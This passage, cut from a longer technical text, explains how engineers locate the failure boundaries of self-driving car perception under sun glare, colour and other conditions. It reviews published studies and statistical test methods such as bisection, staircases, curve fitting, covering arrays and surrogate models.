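The window is very sensitive to values that nobody knows well in advance. If the detector requires a contrast of 0.10 instead of 0.15, the boundary for the pale trailer moves from 15° to 10°. If it requires 0.20, the boundary moves to about 24°. A dirty windscreen that scatters four times as much light doubles the original window to 30°. Glare also depends on the sun's height as well as the offset, since a sun about to set is much dimmer than one 15° up, and the sky and the trailer dim with it. The physics is useful for predicting the direction of an effect and choosing where to test, but locating the boundary requires runs with the actual car.

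A real detector also responds to edges, wheels, shadows and the object's size in the image, so a single contrast threshold can't describe its behavior. It may need much less contrast to detect a large, sharp outline than a small or partly hidden one. A trailer rarely has a single background, and its upper half may blend into the sky while its lower edge stands out against the road. The formula has a sudden step at 15°, but the failure rate in repeated runs would change over several degrees.

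### Colour as the sensor records it

Colour is hard to treat as a measurable condition because people name it by eye. Ceccarelli and Secci explain in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* that the light-sensitive elements in a camera register only shades of grey. Ordinary cameras obtain colour by covering the elements with a mosaic of filters, two green, one red and one blue in each square of four, and estimating the missing values from neighbouring elements.

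Many automotive cameras use other filters. According to Wueller, in *Colors challenges in navigating autonomous vehicles*, makers design their sensors for high sensitivity and dynamic range, and the filters they choose often do little to separate colours. The reading in each channel is

k · ∫ s(λ) · r(λ) · c(λ) dλ,

where λ is the wavelength, s the light source, r the share of light that the object reflects, c the sensitivity of that channel, and k a constant. The integral adds up the product over all wavelengths, so two paints with quite different reflectance curves can produce the same total. Wueller's example is lane markings in Germany, where yellow lines overrule the white ones at roadworks and colour is the only difference between them.

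A toy calculation with only three bands of light, blue, green and red, shows why sunset makes this worse. White paint reflects 80% of each band, and yellow paint reflects 10% of the blue, 70% of the green and 80% of the red. The sensor has a red channel and an unfiltered channel that sums all three bands. In midday light with equal parts of each band, the unfiltered reading is 3.0 times the red one for white paint and 2.0 times for yellow. Near sunset, with a fifth as much blue as red and three fifths as much green, the ratios are 1.8 and 1.55. Software that classified any paint with a ratio below 2.5 as yellow would separate the two paints at noon but call both yellow at sunset. A person still sees a white line as white because human vision adjusts to the colour of the light.

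Paints and fabrics that look alike to people can also register differently on a sensor. Silicon responds to wavelengths from about 380 to 1,050 nanometres, which extends into the infrared, and Wueller notes that many automotive cameras use this infrared sensitivity. Two black jackets may therefore give quite different readings if one dye reflects infrared and the other absorbs it. Clothing that people notice easily may not help a car detect the wearer, as the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found with reflective strips.

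Engineers should therefore replace "pale" in the description of the invented trailer with a reflectance for each camera channel, measured with the car's own lens and filters. From those values and the spectrum of the light, they can calculate the channel readings before testing. Wueller notes that this would require a database of the reflectance of ordinary traffic objects, and that no public one existed when he wrote.

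### Lidar and radar

A lidar times the return of its own infrared pulses, so the brightness of the sky behind a trailer affects it much less than it affects a camera. Direct sun can still mask weak returns. The useful measure of appearance for a lidar is reflectance at the laser's wavelength. For a surface larger than the beam, the returning light falls with the square of the distance, so, all else equal, a trailer that reflects a third as much infrared as another is detectable only about 58% as far away.

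Sunlight and paint have almost no effect on an automotive radar, which uses waves about 4 millimetres long. The conditions to vary for radar would include the object's material, shape, orientation and speed towards or away from the car. The flat side of a trailer returns a strong echo when it squarely faces the radar but may reflect most of the energy elsewhere when it is at an angle. A trailer crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the road, so in that respect it resembles a sign or a bridge. For a car that combines sensors, a failure boundary measured with the camera alone may lie well outside the boundary for the whole car, unless the software brakes only when the camera also detects the object.

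### Measured effects of light on detectors

Regulators have looked into crashes in sun glare, including some involving Teslas, but controlled measurements of how glare affects detectors are scarce. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) takes detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes and tests them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, but not under a low sun.

*FlareX* (2025) compares detections in photographs before and after software removes lens flare. With the flare removed, the detector found bicycles and motorcycles it had missed, and in one example it stopped mistaking bicycles for motorcycles. *LightsOut* (2025) reports a similar improvement for the detector YOLOv11, mostly where flare had covered the objects. Comparing two versions of one photograph is a good design because the scene stays the same. But the evidence consists largely of chosen examples,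 without failure rates or sun offsets, and removing the flare may also change other parts of the image. *LightsOut* also reports that its method struggles with bright images and with flare that fills much of the frame, both of which can easily occur when driving towards a low sun.

*PaniCar* (2025) tested glare at measured levels of ambient light, though the glare came from an emergency vehicle's flashing lights rather than the sun. It filmed a car ten times at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded, measured the ambient light with a meter, and ran four detectors on the videos. The detectors' confidence stayed high if there was enough daylight or if the flashing lights were off, but became unstable when the surroundings were dark and the lights were on. A plausible reason for this interaction is that the same glare reduces contrast more when the background is darker. By the contrast formula,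 adding 500 cd/m² of glare reduces contrast by 6% if the background is 8,000 cd/m² and by 91% if it is 50 cd/m².

### Sun altitude in the NIST simulations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a much larger experiment that varied the sun's position. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) drove a simulated car at 30 mph towards a stop sign in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran five detectors on the images and averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. They counted a run as safe if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stayed at or above 0.75.

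In the first set of runs, cloud, rain, fog, sun azimuth and sun altitude each took three values, and the obstruction in front of the sign had four levels, which made 972 combinations. Fog and sun altitude had the largest effects. The detectors' results varied most with dense fog and the sun at its lowest setting.

That lowest setting was −10°, below the horizon, and the next was 23.33°. The first set therefore compares night with day and skips the elevations where the sun would shine almost straight into a camera. On a level road, a sun 23.33° up has an offset of at least 23.33°, which is already outside the window for the invented pale trailer.

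A second set of 1,056 runs used finer steps and included a case that Vassilev and colleagues describe as severe sun glare. The sun's altitude was again −10°, and the stop sign had an altered contrast, texture and colour. The average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40, both in this case and for an altered sign in clear weather with the sun at 75°. The alteration alone can account for the failure at that distance, so these two runs are not evidence that glare made it worse.

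Other runs suggest how much the weather added to an existing obstruction. With a parked ambulance partly covering the sign on a clear day, the average passed 0.75 only once the car was within 13.55 metres. With the same obstruction, that distance fell to about 12.55 metres on a rainy night and to 11 to 12 metres in combined cloud, rain, fog and darkness. The ambulance shortened the distance most, and the weather shortened it by another metre or two. These are selected cases, however, and the effect of weather on an unobstructed sign could be larger.

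The choice of criterion also affects which conditions count as failures. Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres for the rainy runs, although their own formula gives 50.72 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, so the rainy runs passed a test that was too easy for a wet road. They also measured sensitivity by the disagreement among detectors, which can be low when all of them fail. In one of their two runs with a real car, at 25 mph and with a person partly hiding the stop sign, all five detectors missed the sign until the car reached the stopping distance. A map of disagreement would have shown low sensitivity on that stretch of road, so a failure envelope needs to include the share of runs that miss the sign.

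Neither real-car run varied the sun, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies the weather and that its images are not photorealistic. The study supports the claim that darkness and fog delay these detectors, but it can't show where the failure boundary lies along the sun offset.

### Real cars facing the sun

In *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) tested production cars with driver assistance in natural sunlight. They rented three cars of each of two unnamed models and drove them at 70 mph along 4.5 miles of roughly east–west highway. In each direction, each car made ten trips with the sun between 4° and 20° above the horizon and ten with it above 40°, for a total of 240 trips.

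The researchers recorded requests to the driver to touch the steering wheel, which are weak evidence of whether the cars missed anything. Bends, treetops, other traffic and the direction of travel kept the sun out of the camera's forward view in all but 217 of the 893 recorded events. Of those 217, Model B had 121 with a low sun and 44 with a high one, and Model A had 28 and 24. The researchers found a clear statistical link between Model B's alerts and the sun, and suggested that the car might be prompting the driver to pay more attention in riskier conditions.

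The length of time the sun was in view may explain part of this. Model B issued an alert to put a hand on the wheel about every 34 seconds, with little variation. Even if the sun had no effect on these alerts, more of them would occur with the sun in view on low-sun trips, because a low sun is in view for more of the drive. Model B gave 317 standard alerts on low-sun trips and 292 on high-sun trips, a difference of only about 9%. Model A should have shown the same effect of visibility but did not, though the two cars drove at different times. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many minutes each car spent with the sun in view.

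The test dates also limit how small the sun offset could have been. The tests took place over seven weeks in July and August, when the sun's declination was still well north of the equator. On a stretch of road that ran exactly east or west, the offset would have been at least 18° throughout July and at least 8° until the end of August, so a low sun did not always mean a small offset. Bends in the road could have reduced the offset.

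In a separate closed-track test with the sun above 40°, an inflatable pedestrian crossed in front of each car as it approached at 40 mph. Model A gave no sign of detecting it in any of 120 runs. Testers who had tried Model A only against a low sun could easily have blamed glare for a failure that also happens in good light. Model B displayed the pedestrian in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103, but one of the three cars registered it about 30 metres later than the other two. Cummings and colleagues had already wondered whether some cameras were out of calibration after seeing differences on the highway. If so, cars with the same software can have different failure boundaries, and a result from one car needs checking on others.

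Consumer tests don't yet fill the gap. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, began checking in 2026 whether emergency braking still works when conditions vary. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, reproduces a working draft of the test matrix, which lists low sun glare and dark-coloured targets among the possible variations. But in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), issued in July, the only glare tests for frontal collisions take place at night, with the headlights of an oncoming car. The programme's designers wanted variations that test tracks could repeat reliably, which is difficult with sunlight. Near an equinox the sun moves by a degree every four minutes, so if a crew takes four minutes to reset the car and the target, the next run has a different sun angle.

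## Finding the boundary along one condition

The simplest way to locate a boundary is to vary one condition and hold the rest fixed. For the invented trailer, engineers might vary the sun offset from 0° to 40° while keeping the trailer and the car's speed the same. They would count a run as a failure if the car has no confirmed track of the trailer by the time it is 60 metres away.

### Bisection

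Suppose first that chance plays no part, and that the car misses the trailer at every offset below 14.7° and detects it at every larger one. The engineers don't know this boundary, but they have seen a miss at 0° and a detection at 40°. In bisection, they repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half that has a miss at one end and a detection at the other. The car detects the trailer at 20°, misses it at 10°, detects it at 15°, and misses it at 12.5°, 13.75° and 14.375°. The boundary therefore lies between 14.375° and 15°. Since n tests divide the range by 2ⁿ, six tests reduce 40° to 0.625°. Testing every whole degree between 0° and 40° would take 39 runs and locate the boundary only to within 1°.

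Now suppose that the probability of a miss falls gradually with the offset θ, in degrees:

p(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp((θ − 15)/2)).

This curve is also invented. It passes through 50% at 15°, where the glare calculation in the previous section had a sudden step. At 20° the car still misses the trailer in 7.6% of runs. If the engineers' single run at 20° is a miss, they rule out every angle below 20°, and the car will most likely detect the trailer in all the remaining tests, which approach 20° from above. They then report a boundary between 20° and 20.6°, which is about five degrees too high but looks as precise as a correct answer. The chance that one of the first two tests misleads them in this way is about 15%.

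Running the test five times at each offset and taking the majority result reduces the risk that the search goes the wrong way at 20° to about 0.4%. But a majority vote can only find the offset where the car fails half the time, and the engineers may care about a much lower failure rate.

### Why identical runs differ

Repeated road tests differ because nobody can reproduce the light, dust and timing exactly. Simulated runs often differ too, even with identical settings. Many driving simulators, including CARLA, use game engines, which are designed to draw video games smoothly. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain that a game engine may adjust its time step to the computer's workload and may run calculations in parallel, in an order that changes between runs. In their tests with cars and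 pedestrians, paths in CARLA strayed up to 59 cm from the average. The deviations stayed within 1 cm only when the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and the run ended at the first collision.

Such small differences can change a test's result. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving software. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). The share that switched between pass and fail may be lower, because the 96 include scenarios where the number changed only from, say, one collision to two. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that they tested with different driving software, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied.

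Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Two of the runs used exactly the same command. The five runs produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. (The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences.) The runs matched until a collision and then diverged, so a criterion that applies before any collision, such as a confirmed track by 60 metres, would avoid this variation. But variation can start earlier. In 217 of the 220 scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues ran, the sensor data or driving commands differed between runs almost from the start.

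The car's own software can also make results vary. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical simulation 30 times without sensor noise and still found a spread in the results. It attributes the spread to the timing of messages between programs and to the solver that the car's motion controller uses. The failure probability should include this variation if the same software would vary in the same way on the road, but not variation from the game engine, which can make a sharp boundary look gradual.

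If the simulator and the car's software are both perfectly repeatable, a hundred identical runs produce the same result a hundred times. Engineers then have to vary small details deliberately, such as the trailer's position by a few centimetres, the shutter's timing or the dust on the lens. The measured failure rate depends on how widely they vary these details, so they need to report the ranges with it.

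### Fitting a curve to repeated runs

When results vary, engineers can choose several offsets in advance, run the test repeatedly at each, and fit a curve to the failure rates. Suppose the invented car makes ten runs at each of five offsets, with these results.

| Sun offset | Misses in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| 5° | 10 |
| 10° | 9 |
| 15° | 5 |
| 20° | 1 |
| 25° | 0 |

A common choice is the logistic curve,

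p(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp((θ − m)/s)),

where m is the half-point, the offset at which the car fails half the time, and s is the spread, which is small for a sharp boundary and large for a gradual one. A computer searches for the values of m and s that make the observed results most probable. Here it finds m = 15.0° and s = 2.1°.

Another fifty runs would give slightly different values. Engineers often use a bootstrap to estimate how different. The computer draws ten results at random from the ten at each offset, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the half-points form the interval, here about 13° to 17°. Four times as many runs would roughly halve its width. But the bootstrap understates the uncertainty when all ten results at an offset are the same, because any draw from ten misses is again ten misses, even if the true failure rate is only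 90%.

Sometimes the results separate cleanly, with only misses on one side of a gap and only detections on the other. A vertical step anywhere in the gap then fits the data perfectly, so m has no single best value. In such cases, Bulat and colleagues report a bracket, giving the last value that failed and the first that passed. The bracket is a reasonable estimate of where the failure rate crosses one half, but it doesn't prove that the boundary is sharp. On the invented curve, three runs at 12° and three at 18° would produce all misses at 12° and all detections at 18° about 30% of the time. An engineer who saw that result might call 18° safe, although the car fails there in 18% of runs.

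Fixed test levels also waste runs. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare laboratory handout on hearing tests, trials with an obvious outcome do little to improve the estimate, but testers need a wide range of levels to be sure the range includes the threshold. In the invented results, 40% of the runs are at 5° and 25°, but they supply about 4% of the information on the half-point.

### Staircases

Researchers who study human hearing and sight have long used adaptive staircases, in which each result determines the next test. In the simplest version, the engineers would move the sun 1° further from the camera's axis after every miss and 1° closer after every detection. The offset moves towards the 50% level, where misses and detections are equally likely, and then fluctuates around it.

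Other staircase rules settle at other failure rates. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB* (Grassi, Felline and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of them that goes back to *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971). Under the most common rule, the test gets harder after two successes in a row and easier after any failure. If q is the chance of success in one run, the staircase balances where q² = ½, so q is 70.7%. Requiring three successes in a row gives q³ = ½, so q is 79.4%. On the invented curve, the matching failure rates of 29.3% and 20.6% occur at 16.8° and 17.7°. The method is impractical for rare failures, because a staircase targeting a 1% failure rate would need 69 detections in a row before each step towards the sun.

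A staircase with unequal steps can target any failure rate. According to *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, the staircase balances when the probability of a step multiplied by its size is the same in both directions. For a 10% failure rate, the step away from the sun after each miss must therefore be nine times the step towards it after each detection, for example 4.5° and 0.5°. For a 1% failure rate, the ratio is 99 to 1, so a single miss would move the search far from the boundary.

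Testers usually estimate the boundary from a staircase by averaging the levels at its reversals, the points where it changes direction, leaving out the early ones. Grassi and colleagues report that hearing tests seldom use more than 16 reversals, but each reversal can take several trials. In simulations for *Psychophysical measurements in children*, reaching 20 reversals took an average of 67 trials with the two-in-a-row rule and 146 with the three-in-a-row rule.

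Each trial with a car can be slow. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes to run one CARLA driving scenario, and over two hours for the longest. At 13 minutes each, 67 runs take 14.5 hours and 146 take nearly 32. A staircase's runs must be done in sequence because each depends on the one before, whereas fifty runs at fixed offsets can be done at once on fifty computers. Staircases are therefore most useful where runs have to be done one at a time anyway, as on a test track. Engineers can't control the sun's position there, so they would vary a condition they can control, such as the reflectance of the trailer's side.

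### The chosen level decides the width

The width of the failure envelope depends on the chosen level t as well as on the car. On the invented curve, the boundary at level t lies at

θ = 15 + 2 · ln((1 − t)/t).

For several levels, the table gives the boundary and the length of the window before sunset at an equinox on the invented road, which runs due west.

| Level t | Boundary | Window before sunset |
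|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.6° | 42 minutes |
| 50% | 15.0° | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 19.4° | 78 minutes |
| 1% | 24.2° | 97 minutes |
| 0.1% | 28.8° | 115 minutes |

Two engineers may report different limits for the same failure in the same car, one saying it stops at 15° and the other that it extends to 24°.

The right level depends on the purpose. For comparing two software versions, 50% is a good choice because it is the easiest point on the curve to measure. Deciding where the car may drive requires a lower level, based on how often the car meets such trailers and how bad a miss would be. If a fleet met a thousand pale trailers a year at an offset where the failure rate is 1%, it would miss about ten of them.

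The boundary is much harder to locate at low failure rates. For the fifty invented runs, a standard approximation puts the 1% boundary between about 19° and 30°, compared with 13° to 17° for the half-point. That range is valid only if the logistic shape is right. A curve based on the normal distribution, with the same half-point and the same slope there, would put the 0.1% boundary at 24.9° instead of 28.8°, and fifty runs are too few to distinguish the two shapes.

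Engineers who want to claim a low failure rate at some offset therefore have to make many runs at that offset. If they see no failures in n runs, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Twenty clean runs leave a failure rate of up to about 14% possible. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more requires 299 clean runs, which would take about 65 hours at 13 minutes each. Ruling out 0.1% or more requires about 3,000, or 27 days on one computer. If there is a single miss, ruling out 1% requires 473 runs instead of 299.

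A car that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. On the invented curve, the failure rate falls to 0.1% only at 28.8°, so the engineers would probably have to test several degrees beyond the true 1% boundary of 24.2° before they could show that the rate is below 1%. With limited testing, they would therefore have to report a wider envelope than the real one.

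### Attempting a gap and getting through it

Bulat and colleagues applied curve fitting to complete driving systems in CARLA. They varied one measured condition at a time and estimated two curves for each system. The commitment curve gives the probability that the car attempts to pass, and the competence curve gives the probability that it passes without touching anything. They defined each boundary as the point where the corresponding curve crosses one half.

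In one set of tests, two parked cars narrowed the road's free width from 3.64 metres to nothing in twelve steps. The test car's body was 1.84 metres wide. Bulat and colleagues classed a gap as passable if it was at least 2.30 metres wide, which leaves room for mirrors and a safety margin, so the four narrowest gaps counted as blocked. Each system drove three times at every width.

TFv6, a system with a camera, lidar and radar, had its commitment boundary at 2.82 metres and its competence boundary at 2.84, so it attempted roughly the gaps it could manage. It stopped in all 12 runs at blocked widths, but it was also cautious, refusing 8 of 24 runs at passable widths. The interval for each boundary is about half a metre wide, so the 2 cm difference between them means little.

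BridgeDrive, another learned system, attempted every width, including the one where the parked cars met across the lane. It passed cleanly only at widths of 2.90 metres or more. At narrower widths it kept going and hit the parked cars, pushing one of them up to 55 metres. BridgeDrive and TFv6 have almost the same boundary if failure means not getting through cleanly, but if it means hitting a parked car, BridgeDrive fails in all 12 runs at blocked widths and TFv6 in none.

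The driving score can hide or reverse this difference. With the road fully closed and the same traffic seed, TFv6 scored 39.1 for stopping and BridgeDrive scored 54.5 for forcing its way past, because the score rewards progress along the route. Engineers who defined failure as a low driving score could therefore include correct stops in the failure envelope and leave out some collisions.

The two curves reflect the behavior of the whole car, not just its perception. BridgeDrive may have detected the parked cars and driven on anyway, or it may have misjudged the gap. To tell which, testers would need to record the perception software's output at each width, which is possible only for systems that produce such output. The method is also slow. Testing all seven systems took about 220 hours on a single graphics processor, even with only three runs per variant.

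### When the easy end of the range fails

Bisection, staircases and the logistic curve all assume that failures become steadily more or less common along the axis. That assumption failed in another set of tests by Bulat and colleagues, who placed a vending machine and two waste bins irregularly at the side of an open road. They moved the objects further into the car's path in twelve steps, up to 1.09 metres, always leaving room to pass.

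TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs. The refusals began at the shallowest settings, where nothing stuck out into the lane at all, and the deepest setting was the only one where it passed cleanly every time. Bulat and colleagues suggest that TFv6 was reacting to the clutter and not to how far it intruded. (They also varied the type of object while keeping the intrusion fixed, which bears on whether a failure is specific to one object.)

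TFv6 passed all three runs at the deepest setting, but its failure rate there could still be as high as 63%. If it refused 56% of the time regardless of depth, it would still pass all three runs at any given depth about 9% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that deep intrusions are easier for TFv6, but much better evidence that failures do not simply increase with depth. An engineer who saw a refusal at a shallow depth and expected deeper intrusions to be worse might have concluded that TFv6 fails across the whole range.

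A wide interval can mean that a single boundary describes the data badly. In tests of a left turn across oncoming traffic, TFv6 collided in easy gaps as well as hard ones. The fitted competence boundary was a gap of 2.87 seconds, but its interval ran from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds. If collisions really do occur on both sides of the boundary, more runs might narrow the interval without making the boundary more meaningful.

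For the invented trailer, failures occur in the middle of the luminance range, where the trailer is about as bright as the sky. With the sun far enough from the trailer, engineers who tested only the darkest and lightest trailers would see the car detect both and have no reason to test between them. Failures might also stop at the smallest sun offsets. Seen from a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the roof of a trailer 4.1 metres high and 60 metres away is about 2.6° above the horizontal. The trailer would hide a sun directly behind it and lower than that, which might reduce the glare enough for the car to detect the trailer again.

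It is therefore safer to start with a coarse sweep of the whole range, with several runs at each level, and compare the observed failure rates with the fitted curve. If the rates rise and fall more than chance would explain, the engineers can look for a separate boundary at each crossing. A sweep can still miss a pocket of failures narrower than the gap between levels, so the results should include the spacing.

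### How severe the failures are

The boundary describes how often the car fails, but two conditions with the same failure rate can lead to very different mistakes. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured both the failure rate and the mistakes for Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes camera images and produces a planned path and a written explanation, for example, that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. They altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways: random noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, and two densities of fog.

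For each type of driving situation, they looked for the strongest noise at which the average path error stayed within 15% of the error on unaltered images. The limit was 50 on their scale, both for all clips combined and for lane keeping alone. For stop signals and intersections it was 70, the strongest noise tested. They attribute the difference to traffic lights and crossing vehicles standing out clearly enough to survive noise, whereas following a car or a lane depends on finer detail. The differences are uncertain, because the 95% interval for lane keeping runs from 10 to 70 and only 56% of the bootstrap samples put the limit for stop signals at 70.

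To measure severity, they compared the planned paths from the altered and clean images in cases where the alteration changed the written explanation. They sorted the differences into six bands and treated the top two as severe. Of the changed cases at stop signals, 11.8% were severe, compared with 8.8% at intersections and 2.9% in lane keeping. A plausible reason is that a mistake at a stop signal can turn "stop" into "go", which changes the whole path, while a mistake in lane keeping is usually a small drift.

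These percentages leave out the cases where the explanation stayed the same. Measured against all altered clips, severe cases make up about 2.9% at stop signals, 3.1% at intersections and 0.8% in lane keeping, so the contrast remains. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's claim that the high noise limits go with rare failures is less certain, because the explanation changed in 36% of the tests at intersections and 26% of those in lane keeping. The severity figures also include fog and changes in brightness, which the noise limits do not. A large change of path is not necessarily dangerous, and the study has no data on collisions or near misses. It also covers only one model.

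For the invented trailer, the severity of the failure depends largely on how late the car detects it. The engineers can record the distance at which the car first confirms a track in every run, not just whether it did so by 60 metres. They can then draw both the 60-metre and the 30-metre boundary from the same runs.

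## Mapping several conditions at once

The invented car's 15° limit applies to one trailer, one lens and one speed. A darker trailer or a dirtier lens would change it, so engineers must vary several conditions together to map the whole failure envelope. Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Six conditions with 20 values each (say, sun offset, trailer reflectance, fog density, dust on the lens and the speeds of the two vehicles) make 20⁶ = 64 million combinations. At 13 minutes per run, the CARLA average from the previous section, one computer would need nearly 1,600 years to run them all once.

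With three conditions, a full grid is feasible. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) ran one in simulation for an automated valet parking system, varying the car's speed, the speed of a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle, and when the pedestrian sets off. With 25 values of each, the 15,625 runs took about 43 hours, and 558 of them (3.6%) were failures. At ten seconds per run, 64 million runs would still take 20 years.

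Methods that run fewer tests leave most combinations of conditions untested and rely on an assumption about what happens in them. They differ mainly in that assumption, and each gives wrong results where its assumption is false.

### Testing every pair of values

A covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of values from any two conditions occurs at least once. A stronger version covers every triple. Testers who use one assume that a failure needs only two or three conditions to take particular values, whatever the values of the others. A program usually builds the list one test at a time, choosing each test to include as many missing pairs as possible.

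For six conditions with 20 values each, covering all pairs takes at least 20 × 20 = 400 runs, and covering all triples takes at least 8,000. If each condition has only two values, six runs can cover every pair among as many as ten conditions, which have 1,024 combinations.

In an earlier section's invented rule, the car misses a trailer if the sun is low and either the trailer is pale or the lens is dusty. Four of the eight combinations of these three conditions can cover every pair of values for any two conditions.

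| Sun | Trailer | Lens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pale | Dusty | Missed |
| Low | Dark | Clean | Detected |
| High | Pale | Clean | Detected |
| High | Dark | Dusty | Detected |

The four runs expose the failure, but three pairs of conditions occur only in the failing run: low sun with a pale trailer, low sun with a dusty lens, and a pale trailer with a dusty lens. Three more runs, each keeping a different pair and changing the third condition, would show that low sun with either a pale trailer or a dusty lens is enough to trigger the failure.

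These four runs would miss a failure that needed a low sun, a pale trailer and a clean lens together, because none of them has that combination. An array can also miss a failure that depends on chance. If the car fails to detect the trailer in 30% of runs at some combination, a single run there will usually show no failure. The array tests only the listed values of a condition such as sun angle, and the boundary lies somewhere between two of them.

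Random tests also cover pairs, though less efficiently. About 4,700 random runs would have a 95% chance of including every pair of values in the six-condition example. *Paracosm* (2019), which describes a language and tool for generating driving tests, reports coverage of triples for conditions with discrete values. For continuous conditions it reports dispersion, which measures the size of the largest gap the tests leave. If engineers scale each of six axes from 0 to 1 and want every point to be within 0.05 of a test along every axis, they need ten values per axis, or a million runs, whatever method they use.

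Spreading tests across more driving situations may expose few extra faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compared random test maps with maps chosen to cover more situations, using software with seven deliberate faults. The random maps exposed an average of 4.50 faults each and the chosen maps 5.05, a difference the paper reports as not practically significant.

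### Boundary pairs

A boundary pair is two tests that are close together in the condition space, one that the car passes and one that it fails. If the results are repeatable, the boundary runs between them.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for such pairs with a tool called GenBo. They tested a neural network that keeps a simulated car in its lane, varying the car's starting position, heading and speed while the track and weather stayed the same. A start counts as a success if the car stays in its lane for a set time, for example 12.5 seconds. Two starts count as close if they differ by no more than a fixed amount in position, another in speed and another in heading, so the testers have to state their scale openly. The search has four steps:

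1. Take a start from a good drive, make a slightly altered copy, and run both. If either fails, begin again with another start.
2. Alter the pair repeatedly in small random steps, without running it, to make a chain of pairs that leads away from the original.
3. Run the last pair in the chain. If both starts fail, bisect the chain to find where success turns into failure. If both succeed, extend the chain.
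4. When one start succeeds and the other fails, store the pair and begin again elsewhere.

Engineers can also use the resulting list of pairs for repair. Biagiola and Tonella had an expert driving program take over at the boundary and retrained two networks on the images and steering commands it produced. On separate tracks, the retrained networks succeeded up to three times as often, on average, as the originals.

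Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, used bisection at a later stage of the software. In CARLA, they deleted one vehicle at a time from the list of objects that the planner receives and noted which deletions led to a collision. For each of these vehicles, they found the latest moment it could disappear and still be hit, then the earliest moment it could return without preventing the collision. This isolates a short gap in the vehicle's track that can cause a crash. A random search then restored detections and adjusted positions, keeping each change only if the perception score improved and the planner still failed.

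Bisection finds one crossing of the boundary on each chain. If a chain enters a failing region and comes out on the other side, its last pair succeeds and the search may not find the region. Chance also creates false pairs. On the logistic curve in the previous section, the car misses the trailer in 7.6% of runs at a sun offset of 20°. Two runs at that offset would differ 14% of the time, even though the 50% boundary is five degrees away. Testers therefore need to repeat both members of a pair before they trust it.

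The pairs also have to cover a large surface, since the boundary for six conditions is five-dimensional, whereas for one condition it is a point. Dividing each of five axes into 20 gives 3.2 million patches, so a few hundred pairs cover only a tiny fraction of them. DeepJanus, a boundary search that Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, is designed to spread its results out. According to Sorokin and colleagues, it favours tests that differ from those it has already stored and regularly replaces some of its weaker candidates with new ones.

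### Predicting the runs that nobody has made

A surrogate model is a fast statistical model, fitted to the runs done so far, that predicts the outcome of runs not yet done. A Gaussian process is a common choice for mapping a boundary. It predicts the value at an untested point from the tested points, giving the most weight to those nearby, and provides a standard deviation that grows with distance from the tested points. The method relies on the outcome changing smoothly as conditions change.

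The model needs a length scale for each condition, which determines how far "nearby" extends along that axis. Testers don't know these scales at the start, but the model can estimate them from the test results. If the failure rate changes about as much over 3° of sun offset as over 0.1 of contrast, the model treats the two steps as equally long.

Engineers then use the model to choose the next run. Under the straddle rule, each candidate gets the score

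1.96 · sd − |mean − level|,

where the mean is the predicted failure rate, sd is its standard deviation and the level is the threshold t that defines the envelope. The score is positive if the level lies within the candidate's 95% interval, so that the model can't yet tell which side of the boundary the candidate is on. The table gives the scores of three invented candidates at two levels.

| Candidate | Mean | sd | Score at level 0.5 | Score at level 0.1 |
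|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.098 | −0.302 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.192 | −0.208 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.008 | 0.392 |

At level 0.5 the engineers run B next. A's predicted rate is exactly on the boundary, but that prediction already has little uncertainty. C's prediction is as uncertain as B's, but it is so low that the true rate is unlikely to reach 0.5. At level 0.1 they would run C instead, so runs chosen to locate the 0.5 boundary may be badly placed for the 0.1 boundary.

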